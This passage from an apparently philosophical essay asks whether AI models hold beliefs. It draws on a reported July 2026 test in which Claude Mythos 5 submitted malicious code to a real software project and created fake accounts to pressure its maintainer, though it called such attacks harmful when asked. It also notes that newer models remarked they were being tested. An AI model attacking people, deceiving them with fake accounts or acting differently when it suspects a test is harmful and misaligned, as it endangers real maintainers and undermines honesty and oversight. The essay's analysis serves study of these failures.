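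Even if we use the word "belief", the result needs careful interpretation. If later versions had learned the lesson about the grader better than the lesson about the users, they would differ from earlier versions in their beliefs rather than their goals. Ruling this out requires checking that every version learned both lessons equally well, which means measuring beliefs separately from conduct.

### Calling an attack harmful and carrying it out

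In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported no resulting harm, and describes replaying the scenario in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The model attacked no less often when told that the target was a real, unrelated person, although it often said that attacking would be harmful when the researchers asked it separately.

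Without the word "belief", we can still say that the model attacks in one setting and writes in another that such attacks are harmful, but we can't distinguish between several explanations. The model may have judged the attack harmful and gone ahead anyway. It may make that judgment only when asked, so that the judgment plays no part while it is working on a task. Or it may not have believed that the target was real. (Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested.) The remedies differ too, since more convincing information about the target would help only if the last explanation were right.

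Schwitzgebel would probably call the model an in-between case, like the manager who praises equality and gives the hardest projects to men. That seems a fair description, but it doesn't tell engineers what to change. To find out, they could look for the state that leads the model to call the attack harmful, check whether it is active during an attack, and strengthen it to see whether the attacks stop. They wouldn't need to decide whether to call the state a belief, but they would have to assume that it has something to do with harm.

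In its assessment of the incident, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". This implies that the model believed the accounts were fake and used them to make the maintainer believe they were real. If models have no beliefs, the conduct was closer to camouflage. Birds overlook moths that look like dead leaves, but we don't call the moths dishonest. If people have no beliefs either, the fake accounts could not have deceived anyone, because deceiving someone means giving them a false belief.
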